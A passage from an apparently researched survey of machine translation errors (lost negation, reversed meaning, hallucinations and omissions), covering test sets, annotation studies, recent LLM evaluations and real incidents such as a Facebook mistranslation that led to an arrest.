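Reversals are the hardest errors for these measurements to detect. If a family wants an acquittal overturned and a model writes that it wants a conviction lifted, the model still has to draw on the source for the family, the court and the verdict. It also has to draw on the source when it swaps who binds whom. The shares measure how strongly the source influences a word, not whether that influence leads to the right word. ALTI+ also leaves out the last step of the calculation, in which the model chooses between words such as "acquittal" and "conviction".

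The evidence on lost negation is consistent with this reasoning. *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* traced the flow of information through dedicated translation models that had dropped a "not" and found no deficiency that could help detect or fix the error. The models' internal states distinguished negation words from other words very well, so the information was available but did not always reach the output. Similarly, in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) report that LLMs answering questions could still be wrong when they relied on the right source of information, although relying on the wrong one, such as memory instead of the supplied text, raised error rates by up to 70%.

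## Test sets for reversed meaning

Source shares are of little use for detecting reversals, and general quality scores barely change when one occurs. If a translation omits only "not" from a 20-word reference, the other 19 words still match. A score based on matching words falls only slightly, just as the training loss rises only slightly. Averaging over a test set makes the error even harder to see, because most test sentences contain no negation. Hossain and colleagues found negation in only 10% to 20% of the source sentences in WMT test sets, compared with 23% to 30% of sentences in online reviews, books and conversations. Researchers have therefore built tests of polarity, which is whether a sentence affirms or denies something.

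### Choosing between two translations

A contrastive test doesn't require the model to write anything. The software takes a source sentence x and two finished translations, one correct and one identical except for a deliberate error, and calculates the probability that the model gives to each. The model fails the item if:

P(wrong translation | x) > P(correct translation | x)

In *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?*, Sennrich (2016) used this design for LingEval97, a set of about 97,000 English–German pairs based on news translations. Nearly 27,000 of them test polarity. A program reversed the human translation by adding or deleting *nicht* ("not"), swapping *ein* ("a") and *kein* ("no"), or adding or deleting the prefix *un-*. For "the timing is uncertain", for example, the correct translation has *unsicher* and the wrong one *sicher*.

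The winner of the 2016 WMT competition chose correctly in 98.7% of cases when the wrong translation had an extra negation, but in 92.7% when the wrong translation was missing a negation. The estimated human scores were 99.9% and 98.5%. The system scored lowest on deleted prefixes, at 88.4%, compared with 93.6% for a deleted *nicht*.

Part of this gap may come from the test itself. Adding a negation to an ordinary sentence often makes it odd, so a model can reject the result as unlikely German without using the source. Deleting one usually leaves a normal sentence, like the fluent reversals that occur in practice. The general bias towards short outputs does not fully explain the gap, because Sennrich normalised the scores for length, and swapping *kein* for *ein* does not change the number of words.

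Sennrich points out that the model's own translation may differ from both sentences in the test item. It can therefore reverse the meaning even if the model passed the item, or be correct even if the model failed, so a score of 92.7% does not mean that the system loses 7.3% of negations when it translates.

*Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* repeated the test in 2021 with a Transformer, which scored between 93.2% and 99.8% depending on the alteration. On a similar English–Chinese set, it scored 99.0% when the wrong translation added a negation and 92.1% when it omitted one.

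### Negation in competition systems

Hossain and colleagues examined translations from the 2018 and 2019 WMT competitions, in 17 directions between English and ten other languages. They compared human ratings of sentences with and without negation, and reported that negation lowered quality by more than 60% in some cases.

That percentage can be misleading because the ratings are in standard deviations from each rater's average. Scores near zero are ordinary, and a small change to one can be a large percentage. The best Turkish–English system of 2018 scored 0.045 on all sentences and 0.014 on those with negation. The relative drop of 69% is the largest, but it amounts to only 0.03 standard deviations. The drops for English–Turkish (0.18) and Lithuanian–English (0.14) are larger in absolute terms. For Finnish–English, sentences with negation scored 0.07 higher than the overall average.

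The ratings also cover the whole sentence, so a low rating doesn't show that the negation was wrong. To check, the researchers read the best systems' translations of negated sentences from five languages and marked glaring errors in meaning that involved the negation. They found such errors in 17.2% of the sentences from Turkish, 11.0% from Lithuanian, 8.3% from Russian, 7.5% from German and 2.7% from Finnish. These errors include negations attached to the wrong part of the sentence. Outright contradictions of the reference were rare.

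Their explanation is based on how closely each language's way of expressing negation resembles that of English, which they compared using four features from a database of the world's languages. German and Russian, which mostly negate with a separate word, resemble English more in this respect than Turkish and Lithuanian do. Turkish puts the negation inside the verb, as with the syllable *ma* in *unut-ma-di-m* ("I have not forgotten"), and this syllable changes form with its surroundings.

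Finnish doesn't fit the pattern. It differs from English on most of the four features but had the fewest errors. Hossain and colleagues attribute the low error count to Finnish's negative verb, a separate word that is easy to spot. Their explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and they compared only five languages. The systems also differed in overall quality, and the Turkish one was the weakest of the five in 2018 or 2019.

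Their comparison of rankings is more useful for choosing a system. In 2019, one Russian–English system ranked sixth of 13 on all sentences but last on those with negation. Automatic scores were also often less reliable on sentences with negation. For the 2018 Chinese–English systems, the rank correlation between BLEU and human ratings was 0.80 on sentences without negation and 0.47 on those with it.

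Other tests from the same period gave better results. *Linguistic evaluation of German-English Machine Translation using a Test Suite* (2019) reports "hardly any mistakes" on negation, although the systems handled only 75.6% of all test items correctly. The test items are artificial, which may explain why they were easier than negated sentences in the news.

### Dropped, misplaced or mistranslated

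*Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* also classified how a Transformer handled each negation in its own translations. The model translated 95.7% of them correctly from English to German, 94.8% from German to English, 93.4% from English to Chinese and 91.7% from Chinese to English. These figures include acceptable rephrasings without a negative word.

In three of the four directions, the most common error was a dropped negation. A Chinese passage in which Murillo, unhappily, heard of something became "fortunately, Murillo knew that". From German to English, the model dropped no negations but sometimes mistranslated the negated word. Misplaced negations made up less than 1% in every direction, though they had been the most common negation error in older statistical systems. In one example, not meeting for a week became "no one could meet for a week". All the source sentences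 in this part of the study contained a negation, so only the contrastive test covered negations that the model added to affirmative sentences.

Some dropped negations were part of Chinese idioms that the software treated as single units. When the researchers split the idioms into separate characters, the model translated some of the missing negations, but not the second "not" in a phrase meaning "not tall, not short".

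The model's internal states still held information about the negation, but more clearly in the encoder than in the decoder. Small classifiers recognised Chinese negation words with an F1 score of 0.70 from the encoder's states and 0.47 from the decoder's, where F1 combines missed and false detections on a scale from 0 to 1. Attention did not help to find the errors, because correctly translated negation words received between 1% and 68% of the model's attention, and most of the dropped ones fell within the same range.

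The researchers instead suspect that the training data leads models to drop negations. In about 17% of the Chinese–English sentence pairs, only one side contained a common negation word, usually the Chinese side. Many of these pairs are good translations, such as "unclear" for "not clear", but they may teach a model that it can leave out a negative word. The estimate is rough, since 30 of the 100 pairs checked were misclassified. Nobody retrained the model on filtered data to see whether it dropped fewer negations.

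### Recent LLMs

These results describe systems from 2016 to 2021. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, from October 2026, tested six open LLMs from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The models preserved the polarity of the main clause in at least 97% of translations from English into French, Vietnamese and Chinese, and in at least 93% of translations from those languages into English.

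The researchers built the test set from FLORES-200, a collection of sentences that professionals translated into about 200 languages. They selected 795 candidate sentences of 6 to 30 English words, and an LLM tried to reverse the main clause in all four languages while changing nothing else. For example, "Schneider testified via videolink" became "Schneider did not testify via videolink". A second LLM checked that each reversal was natural, applied to the right verb and meant the same in every language. Only 216 items passed, each with an affirmative and a negative version.

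The second LLM, GPT-5.6 Terra, also judged the translations. It labelled each translated main clause as affirmative, negated, missing or unclear. The software compared that label with the known polarity of the source, and missing or unclear clauses counted as failures. The remaining 3% to 7% therefore includes refusals, comments, text in the wrong language and ambiguous sentences as well as reversals. The published percentages do not separate these, so the rate of reversals could be considerably lower.

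It could also be higher, because the label covers only one kind of reversal. The earlier mistranslation of "not spare" as "not spend" would presumably not be counted. The judge may also make mistakes. Human evaluators agreed with it in 93.7% of 1,728 cases, but they were checking translations that the researchers had deliberately altered, which is harder than labelling polarity. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge had accepted an alteration that the human rejected.

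A second test set of short, simple sentences shows how a word-matching check can overstate the problem. The six models each translated 100 negated Chinese sentences into English, and a program found no negation word in 49 of the 600 translations. The researchers read those 49 and found that 44 expressed the negation with words such as "unclear" or "dissatisfied". That leaves five possible errors, or 0.8% of all the translations.

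### Reversing a translation from inside the model

The study's main experiment reversed translations deliberately. For each language, the researchers took 150 pairs of sentences such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". They recorded the vector h that the model computed at a chosen word and layer, and averaged the differences:

d = average of (h for the negative sentence − h for the affirmative one)

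They then had the model translate new sentences while changing the vectors of the source words from h to h + αd. A positive α should add a negation to the translation, and a negative α should remove one. The change counted as a success only if the polarity flipped and the translation kept its other content, stayed in the right language and did not become repetitive.

On English sources with Gemma 3 4B, one of the smaller models, the method added a negation in 98% of cases and removed one in 88%. The direction d from English also worked on French, Vietnamese and Chinese sources, with success rates of 48% to 100% for adding and 77% to 99% for removing, depending on the model and language. The researchers also found single features, small components of these vectors, that could control polarity. One in Gemma responded mainly to negation words, and changing it alone flipped at least 91% of translations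 in each of the four languages.

As a control, they used random vectors of the same size, which typically added no negations but removed up to 8%. Disturbing the model internally can apparently remove a "not" much more easily than it can add one. Older results showed a similar imbalance, with models more likely to lose a negation than to add one.

The experiment shows that changing one internal signal is enough to reverse a translation's meaning. The rest of the translation stays intact, which makes such errors hard to see. The experiment does not show that natural reversals arise this way.

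### Translating "not" and acting on it

A model that translates negation well may still answer negated questions badly. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight LLMs ordinary questions and then negated versions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", where any city except Madrid would be acceptable. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

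Four of the models were also tested in the translation study. Llama 3.1 8B repeated its answer most often, at 71%, but was one of the six that preserved polarity in at least 93% of translations. A model translates "not" by carrying it over into the other language, but to answer the question it has to reject "Madrid", which everything else in the question supports. Yoon and colleagues found that models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it, because negation only suppresses the original answer, sometimes too weakly. Some repetitions may also be reasonable guesses about what the user meant, since few people would ask such a question on purpose.

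### Harder forms of reversal

The high scores of recent LLMs come from tests on main clauses with a plain "not" or its equivalent. Meaning can reverse in many other ways, which the studies described here cover unevenly.

| Form | Example of a reversal | Tested in these studies? |
|---|---|---|
| Negative prefix | "uncertain" becomes "certain" | Yes, in older English–German models |
| Scope | "not everyone left" becomes "no one left" | Only by hand, in older models |
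| Opposite word | "not spare" becomes "not spend" | Only by hand, in older models |
| Double negation | "not impossible" becomes "impossible" | No separate test |
| "Unless" and "until" | "unless it rains" becomes "if it rains" | No separate test |
| Swapped roles | "the bank sued the firm" becomes "the firm sued the bank" | No separate test |

*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* leaves prefixes and verbs with a negative meaning, such as "fail" and "lack", to future work. The models' use of "unclear" in English shows that they can write such words correctly, but it doesn't show how reliably they translate them from a source text.

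The scope of a negation is the part of the sentence it applies to. The 2026 test set excluded sentences with ambiguous scope and verbs like "think", where "I don't think he left" usually means "I think he didn't leave". Hossain and colleagues note that in English, "not X and Y" can mean either that both are false or that at least one is, whereas Russian, Italian and Hungarian allow only the first reading. A word-for-word translation into one of those languages can therefore change "at least one is false" to "both are false".

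Double negation poses two opposite problems. In "not impossible", the negatives cancel out, so losing one reverses the meaning. But the Russian for "There was nothing I could do" uses two negative words to express a single negation. Translating both literally would give "I could not do nothing", which in standard English means the opposite. The French sentences in the 2026 study's short test set use only the plain *ne … pas* for negation, without words such as *rien* ("nothing") or *jamais* ("never").

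"Until" is tricky because a correct translation may or may not keep the negation. Hossain and colleagues give a Spanish sentence that can be translated as either "The thief was not worried until the police arrived" or "The thief only worried when the police arrived". If a model dropped "not" from the first, the thief would be worried before the police came and calm afterwards. The researchers saw recurring errors where negation met expressions of time, but did not count them separately. In *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025*, Manakhimova, Kunilovskaya and colleagues (2025) treat sentences that begin "It wasn't until" as a problem of word order and emphasis, not of reversed meaning.

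Some reversals involve no negation word. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 examples from contributors who tried to make current systems fail. An example qualified only if at least eight of ten systems failed it, or nearly that share where fewer were available. In one, a German speaker sarcastically tells someone that they have made a fine mess of things, and a system translates the remark as "Well, you did a great job." In another, a Hausa sentence about torrential rain became one about something that happens "occasionally". In a third, from a classical Telugu poem, some men are afraid to approach a bow, but in one system's modern Telugu version they approach it.

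The collection's list of translation difficulties has no category for negation. This may mean that current systems rarely mistranslate plain negation, but the evidence is weak because the categories are broad and contributors chose what to submit. Contributors also looked for failures, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how common any of these errors are.

Swapped roles have been tested least, although they occurred in the translations of Pali scripture. The closest measurement comes from LingEval97, which includes 2,520 pairs with the German pronoun *sie* ("she" or "they"). In these pairs, changing the verb ending changed who was acting but left the sentence grammatical. The systems chose correctly in only 87% to 90% of them. A contrastive test of true role swaps would be easy to build in German, where the articles often show who does what. *Der Hund beißt den Mann* means "the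 dog bites the man", and *Den Hund beißt der Mann* means "the man bites the dog".

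## How often human annotators find these errors

To measure how often hallucinations, omissions and reversals occur in translations of ordinary text, researchers have to choose source texts without regard to difficulty, translate them and count the errors. Two well-known collections, HalOmi and the 3,415 German–English translations that professionals classified for Guerreiro and colleagues, are unsuitable for this because they contain far more suspicious outputs than a random sample would. The researchers included more of these outputs to have enough failures to study.

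Published figures also use different units, so the same translation can yield very different percentages. Suppose a text has 1,000 sentences of 20 words each, and its translation leaves out two words in each of 20 sentences. Then 2% of the sentences contain an omission, but only 0.2% of the words are missing. If annotators marked 200 errors of all kinds, omissions make up 10% of the errors.

### More than 100 translation directions

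The widest survey, *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023), uses software rather than human annotators to count hallucinations. It covers more than 100 translation directions, counting English to Welsh and Welsh to English as two. It mainly examines M2M-100, a family of dedicated translation models for 100 languages, with 418 million, 1.2 billion and 12 billion parameters. It also tests SMaLL100, a small model trained to imitate the largest of these, and the version of ChatGPT available in March 2023. The source texts come from Wikipedia, news and material about COVID-19.

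In some directions, well over 10% of the translations were hallucinations. Slator's *Machine Translation Hallucination*, a trade-press summary, lists English–Pashto, Tamil–English, English–Asturian, and both directions between English and Azerbaijani and between English and Welsh. In languages with little training text, detached hallucinations were more common and oscillatory ones less common. Detached hallucinations are the more deceptive kind, and these are the languages in which the fewest people can check the result. The researchers conclude that the models rely less on the source in these languages, which fits the low source shares that Ferrando and colleagues measured for Zulu and Xhosa.

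The same researchers measured how often a small change to the source causes a hallucination. They misspelled words, changed capital letters or inserted a common word at the start, and had the models translate from English into 31 languages. For each language, they took the sentences that all five models had translated reasonably well and used only the 20% with the best average scores. A translation counted as a hallucination if the change made its score fall below 3 on a variant of BLEU.

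| Model | Little training text (7 languages) | Moderate amount (19 languages) | Large amount (5 languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2M-100, 418 million parameters | 0.261% | 0.140% | 0% |
| M2M-100, 1.2 billion | 0.083% | 0.035% | 0% |
| M2M-100, 12 billion | 0.296% | 0.017% | 0% |
| SMaLL100, 330 million | 0.213% | 0.009% | 0.017% |
| ChatGPT (March 2023) | 0.059% | 0.183% | 0% |

All these rates are below 0.3%, although the same models exceeded 10% on unaltered text in some translation directions. The results do not conflict, because the second experiment excluded every sentence that a model could not translate properly in the first place. In languages with little training text, most hallucinations presumably occur on those sentences.

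Larger models did not always make fewer of these errors. The 12-billion-parameter version had the highest rate in the languages with the least training text, and SMaLL100 did slightly better than the model it was trained to imitate. The researchers credit SMaLL100's training on the same number of sentence pairs in every direction, which kept the major languages from dominating, and its smaller decoder, which depends more on what the encoder extracts from the source. Unlike the dedicated translation models, ChatGPT failed mostly by writing in the wrong language, adding text or not translating at all.

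M2M-100 and the ChatGPT of 2023 are long out of date, but the Dinka and Kanuri examples in *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (January 2026) show that languages with little training text are still a weak point for LLM translators. In a public health warning, a translation that is on topic but has the wrong content may be the most dangerous kind of failure, because readers have no reason to suspect it.

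### Additions and omissions marked by professionals

For widely used languages, much of the evidence comes from professional translators who mark each error in a translation and label its category and severity. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) applied this method to entries in the 2020 WMT competition and to human translations. According to Vamvas and Sennrich, the annotations confirmed that leading systems still added and omitted words, with omissions more common.

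Additions made up 1.8% of the errors marked in English–German translations, and the annotators rated only 6.7% of them as major. Human translations contained more additions than machine translations, with average penalties of 0.067 and 0.025 points, although they had fewer errors in every other category. In Chinese–English, the human translations were also worse on omissions. The researchers suggest that human translators sometimes give up a little accuracy to make a text more fluent. An addition marked by an annotator may therefore be a change the translator made for fluency rather than an invented fact.

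The worst hallucinations, in which the target has no relation to its source, may fall under non-translation, the scheme's category for badly garbled sentences. Non-translations made up only 0.2% of the English–German errors, but all of them were major. The systems received an average of 0.083 penalty points for them, more than three times as many as for additions.

*Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2026) used similar annotations from the 2024 competition, in which LLMs competed with dedicated translation models. The data include about 3,000 translated documents for each of two language pairs, English–German and Japanese–Chinese. Omitted content made up 0.2% of the characters in one pair and 1.1% in the other. If the average omission were 20 characters long, there would be one per 10,000 characters in the better pair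 and one per 1,800, or roughly one a page, in the worse. These figures combine strong and weak systems, so the best systems probably omitted less.

The annotations do not give a rate for reversals. Flamich and colleagues list the accuracy errors that annotators found in these two language pairs, including additions, omissions, mistranslations, wrong gender and leftover source text. No category is reserved for reversed meaning, so a lost "not" presumably counts as a mistranslation, along with much less serious errors. For English–Spanish, the annotators used a different list with separate categories for additions and "MT hallucination", so the share of additions is not comparable between the two lists.

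*SiniticMTError* (2025) provides counts for translation into Mandarin and Cantonese, with one model for each language.

| Human annotations | Mandarin | Cantonese |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions as a share of all errors | 14.2% | 21.6% |
| Additions as a share of all errors | 2.3% | 6.8% |
| Omissions per 1,000 sentences | 266 | 1,365 |
| Additions per 1,000 sentences | 43 | 428 |

Per sentence, omissions are five times as frequent in the Cantonese translations as in the Mandarin ones, and additions are ten times as frequent. The difference is smaller when measured as a share of all errors, with omissions making up 14.2% in Mandarin and 21.6% in Cantonese, because the Cantonese translations have many more errors of every kind. Many of the marked errors in the collection are minor, but there is still about one omission for every four Mandarin sentences, so small losses are routine in some systems'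 output.

### Marked hallucinations in 38 language pairs

In *HAT*, Chatterjee, Li and colleagues (2026) released 350,959 translations in which professional translators had marked hallucinated words. Earlier collections of this kind had at most a few thousand examples. HAT covers 38 language pairs with about 8,000 to 10,000 translations each, divided into sets for training, developing and testing detection software.

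A translation can be nearly useless and still contain only a few hallucinated words. In one Arabic–English example, the medieval scholar al-Dhahabi remarks that a certain booklet contains objectionable reports. The English is badly garbled, calling him "the golden" and ending the remark with "is a joke". Annotators marked only "is a joke", about 7% of the translation, as hallucinated. A reader can trace "the golden" to the source because it translates the scholar's name literally, but nothing in the Arabic accounts for "is a joke".

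HAT's purpose affects how to interpret the share of its translations that contain a mark. If a certain kind of severe hallucination occurs once in 3,000 translations, a random sample of 9,000 would contain about three, far too few to train or test software. People building such a collection therefore have good reason to seek out hallucinations, count milder ones or use weaker translation systems. Each choice raises the share of marked translations above what a user of a good system would encounter.

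### One hallucination in 3,000 translations

Wu and colleagues had to search about 16.3 million translations to collect severe hallucinations from commercial LLMs. For each of 11 widely used languages, they randomly drew 370,000 English source texts from WMT material and a collection of web text, for a total of 4.07 million. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max each translated all of them.

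Three other LLMs (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) checked every translation for hallucinations. If at least two of them found one, the translation went to a team of five professional linguists. The linguists confirmed 5,435 hallucinations, about 0.03% of all the translations, and these became the benchmark HalloMTBench. Apple researchers found a higher average rate, 0.127%, in news translations by the smaller model ALMA-7B-R before they trained it on its own hallucinations.

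The figure of 0.03% is useful because the original source texts were a random sample, but it is probably too low even for the errors it covers. The linguists saw only what the LLM judges had flagged, so any hallucination that two of the three judges missed was never counted. The benchmark also has only four categories: untranslated text, the wrong language, repetition and "extraneous addition". The last covers only specific factual information that the source does not contain, such as the shop where someone bought a television box, so smaller additions do not count. Omissions and reversals have no category, so a translation that dropped half its source or stated the opposite could pass as faithful.

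Refusals have no category of their own either, although they were prominent in another search. Vasileva and Sim looked for hallucinations among low-scoring translations from English into Chinese, Russian and Japanese. Most of those they found were refusals to translate or explanations added to the translation. The refusals involved obscenities, threats and copyrighted material. Natural examples were so scarce that they had to combine several sources of data.

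Anyone who reads the target language would notice many of the hallucinations in HalloMTBench, because they are in the wrong language. Wrong-language output made up 69.2% of GPT-4o-mini's cases and 66.8% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's, while 68.8% of Qwen3-Max's cases involved extraneous additions. Two models with the same overall hallucination rate could therefore pose very different risks, since readers can more easily spot Spanish in place of Portuguese than an invented detail such as a shop.

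The number of cases also varied greatly by language, from 1,025 for Portuguese (about 7 per 10,000 translations) to 51 for Chinese (about 0.3 per 10,000). Part of the difference arose because models confused similar languages, often writing Spanish instead of Portuguese and Chinese instead of Japanese. They confused Korean with Chinese less often, which Wu and colleagues attribute to Korean's different script.

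Some of the wrong-language cases may not be errors. In one published example, the model was asked to translate "Small arms" followed by two dates into Japanese, and its output was labelled as Chinese. The output is correct Japanese, because the four characters used for "small arms" are also the standard Japanese term and both languages write dates the same way. The example does not show how common such mislabelling is, but it is most likely in very short texts without the grammatical words that distinguish the two languages.

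### Why the benchmark rates are a thousand times higher

Wu and colleagues then had 17 LLMs translate the source texts of the 5,435 cases. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest hallucination rate, at 33.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 33.5% and GPT-4o at 33.6%. Most of the others were below 58%, but Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small translation model from ByteDance, reached 84.0%.

These rates are about a thousand times the 0.03% in the original sample because every source sentence in the benchmark had already caused at least one of four models to hallucinate. Suppose four models each translate the same 10,000 sentences, and each hallucinates on a different three, a rate of 0.03%. The researchers then keep only those 12 sentences and have every model translate them again. If each model repeats its own three errors and makes no new ones, its rate is now 25%, even though it has not become worse.

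The benchmark rates can still help to compare models. Selection alone does not explain why GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each failed on about a third of the sources, since neither had produced any of the original cases. Some texts are apparently difficult for many models. However, mislabelled cases would have a similar effect, because a correct Japanese translation that the judges mistake for Chinese is likely to recur across models.

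Another problem with the comparison is that the three LLMs that selected the candidates also judged which of the new translations were hallucinations. Two of them, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had two of the three lowest hallucination rates. The experiment cannot show whether they translate better or are more lenient towards translations like their own.

Wu and colleagues report that the judges agreed with the linguists in 93.7% of the extraneous additions and in at least 99.86% of the other cases. High agreement was almost guaranteed, because the researchers measured it on the 5,435 confirmed hallucinations, which were collected only because at least two of the same judges had flagged them. To learn how many hallucinations the judges miss, the linguists would have had to examine a sample of the translations that the judges passed.

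### Length and reinforcement learning

In the original multimillion-text sample, the hallucination rate varied with the length of the source. It was highest, at about 0.24% (about one in 400), for texts of fewer than 50 characters, lowest between 100 and 499 characters, and then rose steadily. Wu and colleagues suggest that short texts give a model too little context and that models fail to track the content of long ones, but they did not test either explanation. The high rate for short texts could come partly from texts whose language is hard to identify, as in the Japanese example.

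A low rate per translation can still add up over a long document. If a report has 500 passages and each independently has a 0.03% chance of a hallucination, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9997⁵⁰⁰, or about 14%. At a rate of 0.24%, it is about 70%. These figures only illustrate the scale, because real errors are not independent, since one document tends to have one subject and style.

Wu and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good complete answers, makes wrong-language output more common. They mainly compare two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V3, which they treat as the base model, had trouble with Arabic. DeepSeek-R1, trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, had a wrong-language rate of 87.9% for Vietnamese. They also cite Qwen3-Max, with rates of 85.7% for Russian and 83.3% for Arabic.

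The evidence for this claim is thin. Comparing one pair of models that are weak in different languages cannot isolate the effect of a training method, and Qwen3-Max has no counterpart in the comparison trained without reinforcement learning. The counts may also be very small, since 85.7% is six out of seven and 83.3% is five out of six. Other researchers have found that such training leads models to mix languages while reasoning, so the explanation is plausible, but HalloMTBench does not show that it holds for translation.

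The 17 models came out between October 2024 and September 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen) have since released newer ones.

### Major errors in Pali scripture

Metzger and colleagues tested several of these newer models in May 2026, and their error categories include omissions and reversals. Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each translated the same 1,700 passages from the Pali Canon into English, producing 6,800 translations. The passages had a median length of 34 Pali words, and the researchers had removed very short and repetitive ones but had not looked for ones that models get wrong.

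Three published English translations by Buddhist monks served as references. The researchers first used software to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the lists for the three human translations. They then calculated a "drift" score:

drift = distance of the LLM translation from the average / mean distance of the human translations from it

A drift of 1 means that the LLM translation is about as far from the average as a typical human one. The researchers flagged the 1,203 translations with a drift above 1.5. Three LLM judges (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview) then compared each flagged translation with the Pali and the human versions, without being told which model had produced it. By majority, they classed 865 as valid variations, 169 as having minor errors and another 169 as having major errors.

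| Type of major error | Grok 4.3 | Other three models together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission or truncation | 48 | 4 | 52 |
| Doctrinal term | 19 | 16 | 35 |
| Who does what to whom | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Addition or hallucination | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Negation or reversed meaning | 13 | 5 | 18 |
| Unresolved abbreviation of repeated text | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Other | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| All major errors | 116 | 53 | 169 |

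Almost all the omissions came from Grok 4.3, so the totals overstate the danger of omission in the other three models. Those models most often made mistakes with doctrinal terms and with who does what to whom. In 5,100 translations, they made 4 major omissions and 17 errors of role or negation. Completeness checks would have caught many of Grok's worst errors but few of the others'. The models had to return batches of passages in a fixed data format, which may have contributed to Grok's truncated output, but the audit did not test this.

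The major errors found amount to 0.5% of all 1,700 passages for GPT-5.5, 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6.8% for Grok 4.3. These figures are minimums, because the judges did not examine translations with a drift of 1.5 or less. In the flagged translations, the differences between the first three models were within the margin of uncertainty.

One role error is in the verse about Māra's daughters, where the model made their father the captive. All three judges and the human adjudicator called this a major error. Its drift was 2.48.

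A correct translation of another verse had a much higher drift, 4.67. In the verse, the monk Samiddhi says that he does not know his time and therefore begs for alms without having enjoyed himself first. The translation was terse and used "beg" where the human translators had chosen longer phrases, but it kept the meaning. Drift measures how unusual a translation is, so a reversal that keeps most of the expected words can have a lower drift than a faithful but terse translation.

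LLMs assigned the labels, so one of the researchers, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 300 translations to check whether a human would agree. The researcher did not see the LLM judges' decisions or the names of the models. The sample included both flagged translations and ones with low drift.

| Human's label | Judges: valid | Judges: minor error | Judges: major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 213 | 14 | 0 |
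| Minor error | 36 | 17 | 5 |
| Major error | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The judges and the human agreed on 80% of the labels. Each found 15 major errors, but only 10 were the same. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.65 for separating major errors from all other labels and 0.42 for all three labels. The judges never called a translation valid when the human found a major error, or found a major error when the human called it valid. However, they accepted as valid 36 of the 58 translations that the human labeled as minor errors. The total of 169 major errors is therefore more trustworthy than any single label, and the count of minor errors is probably too low. The human was one of the study's researchers, and no second expert checked the labels.

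The human's labels allow a rough estimate of how many major errors the drift threshold missed. Of 200 translations with a drift of 1.5 or less, 3 had major errors. The rate was 1% for drift below 1 and 2% for drift between 1 and 1.5. If these rates hold for all 5,597 unflagged translations, those translations contain another 56 to 112 major errors, which would bring the overall rate to between 3% and 4%. Because this estimate is based on only three cases, the true number could be well outside that range.

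Most of the major errors were specific to one model. Of the 150 passages where the judges found a major error, 132 had one in only one model's translation, 17 in two and 1 in three. The other models' translations may contain more errors, since 322 of the 600 translations of these passages had not been flagged and so were not checked. Still, the pattern differs from HalloMTBench, where the same source texts led to errors in many models.

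Pali is a demanding test because the texts are old, compressed and full of technical terms. The models also translated each passage without the surrounding discourse, which the human translators had. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, or set it to a minimum for Gemini. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often these errors occur in translations of business letters or news in major languages. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to the tested models, including GPT-6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 4, and the audit cannot show whether these make the same errors less often.

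## Documented failures in courts, hospitals, newsrooms and online services

Court opinions, official statements and news reports describe translation errors that people acted on, and often identify the check that would have prevented the harm. They cover far fewer errors than annotation studies, which can measure how often translations go wrong but use translations that nobody acts on. Several of the reported cases involve ordinary mistranslations rather than hallucinations, omissions or reversals, and one involves a translation that is arguably correct.

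### A greeting translated as a threat

In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself leaning against a bulldozer at the Israeli settlement where he worked. His Arabic caption meant "good morning". Facebook's automatic translation turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him.

The police confirmed only part of this story. A spokeswoman told The Times of Israel that officers had arrested the man "on suspicion of incitement" and released him shortly afterwards (*Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*, 2017). The rest comes from the newspaper Haaretz, whose account the police would neither confirm nor deny, according to Arab News (*'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian*, 2017). Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* quotes a Haaretz passage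 reporting that no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest.

It is unclear whether this error was a mistranslation or a hallucination. Haaretz explains, and Days of Palestine repeats, that Facebook's transliteration of the greeting was not a real Arabic word but could look like the verb "to hurt". If so, the error was a mistranslation by the test that Dale and colleagues gave their annotators, because there is a reasonable theory of how one word led to the other. But Language Log calls the explanation puzzling, and without it "hurt" is unconnected to anything in the caption, which would make the error a hallucination. It was not a reversal, since a threat is not the opposite of a greeting.

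The cause is also unclear. IBTimes UK's *Palestinian arrested by Israeli police after Facebook mistranslated his 'good morning' post* notes that Facebook had announced its switch to neural translation that August. The timing suggests that a neural system may have translated the caption, but it does not establish which system did or why it failed.

The photograph seemed to support the false caption because attackers had used bulldozers before, as The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026) explains. The Hebrew and English translations agreed, but both came from the same company's software, so comparing them would not have exposed the error.

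### Consent to a police search

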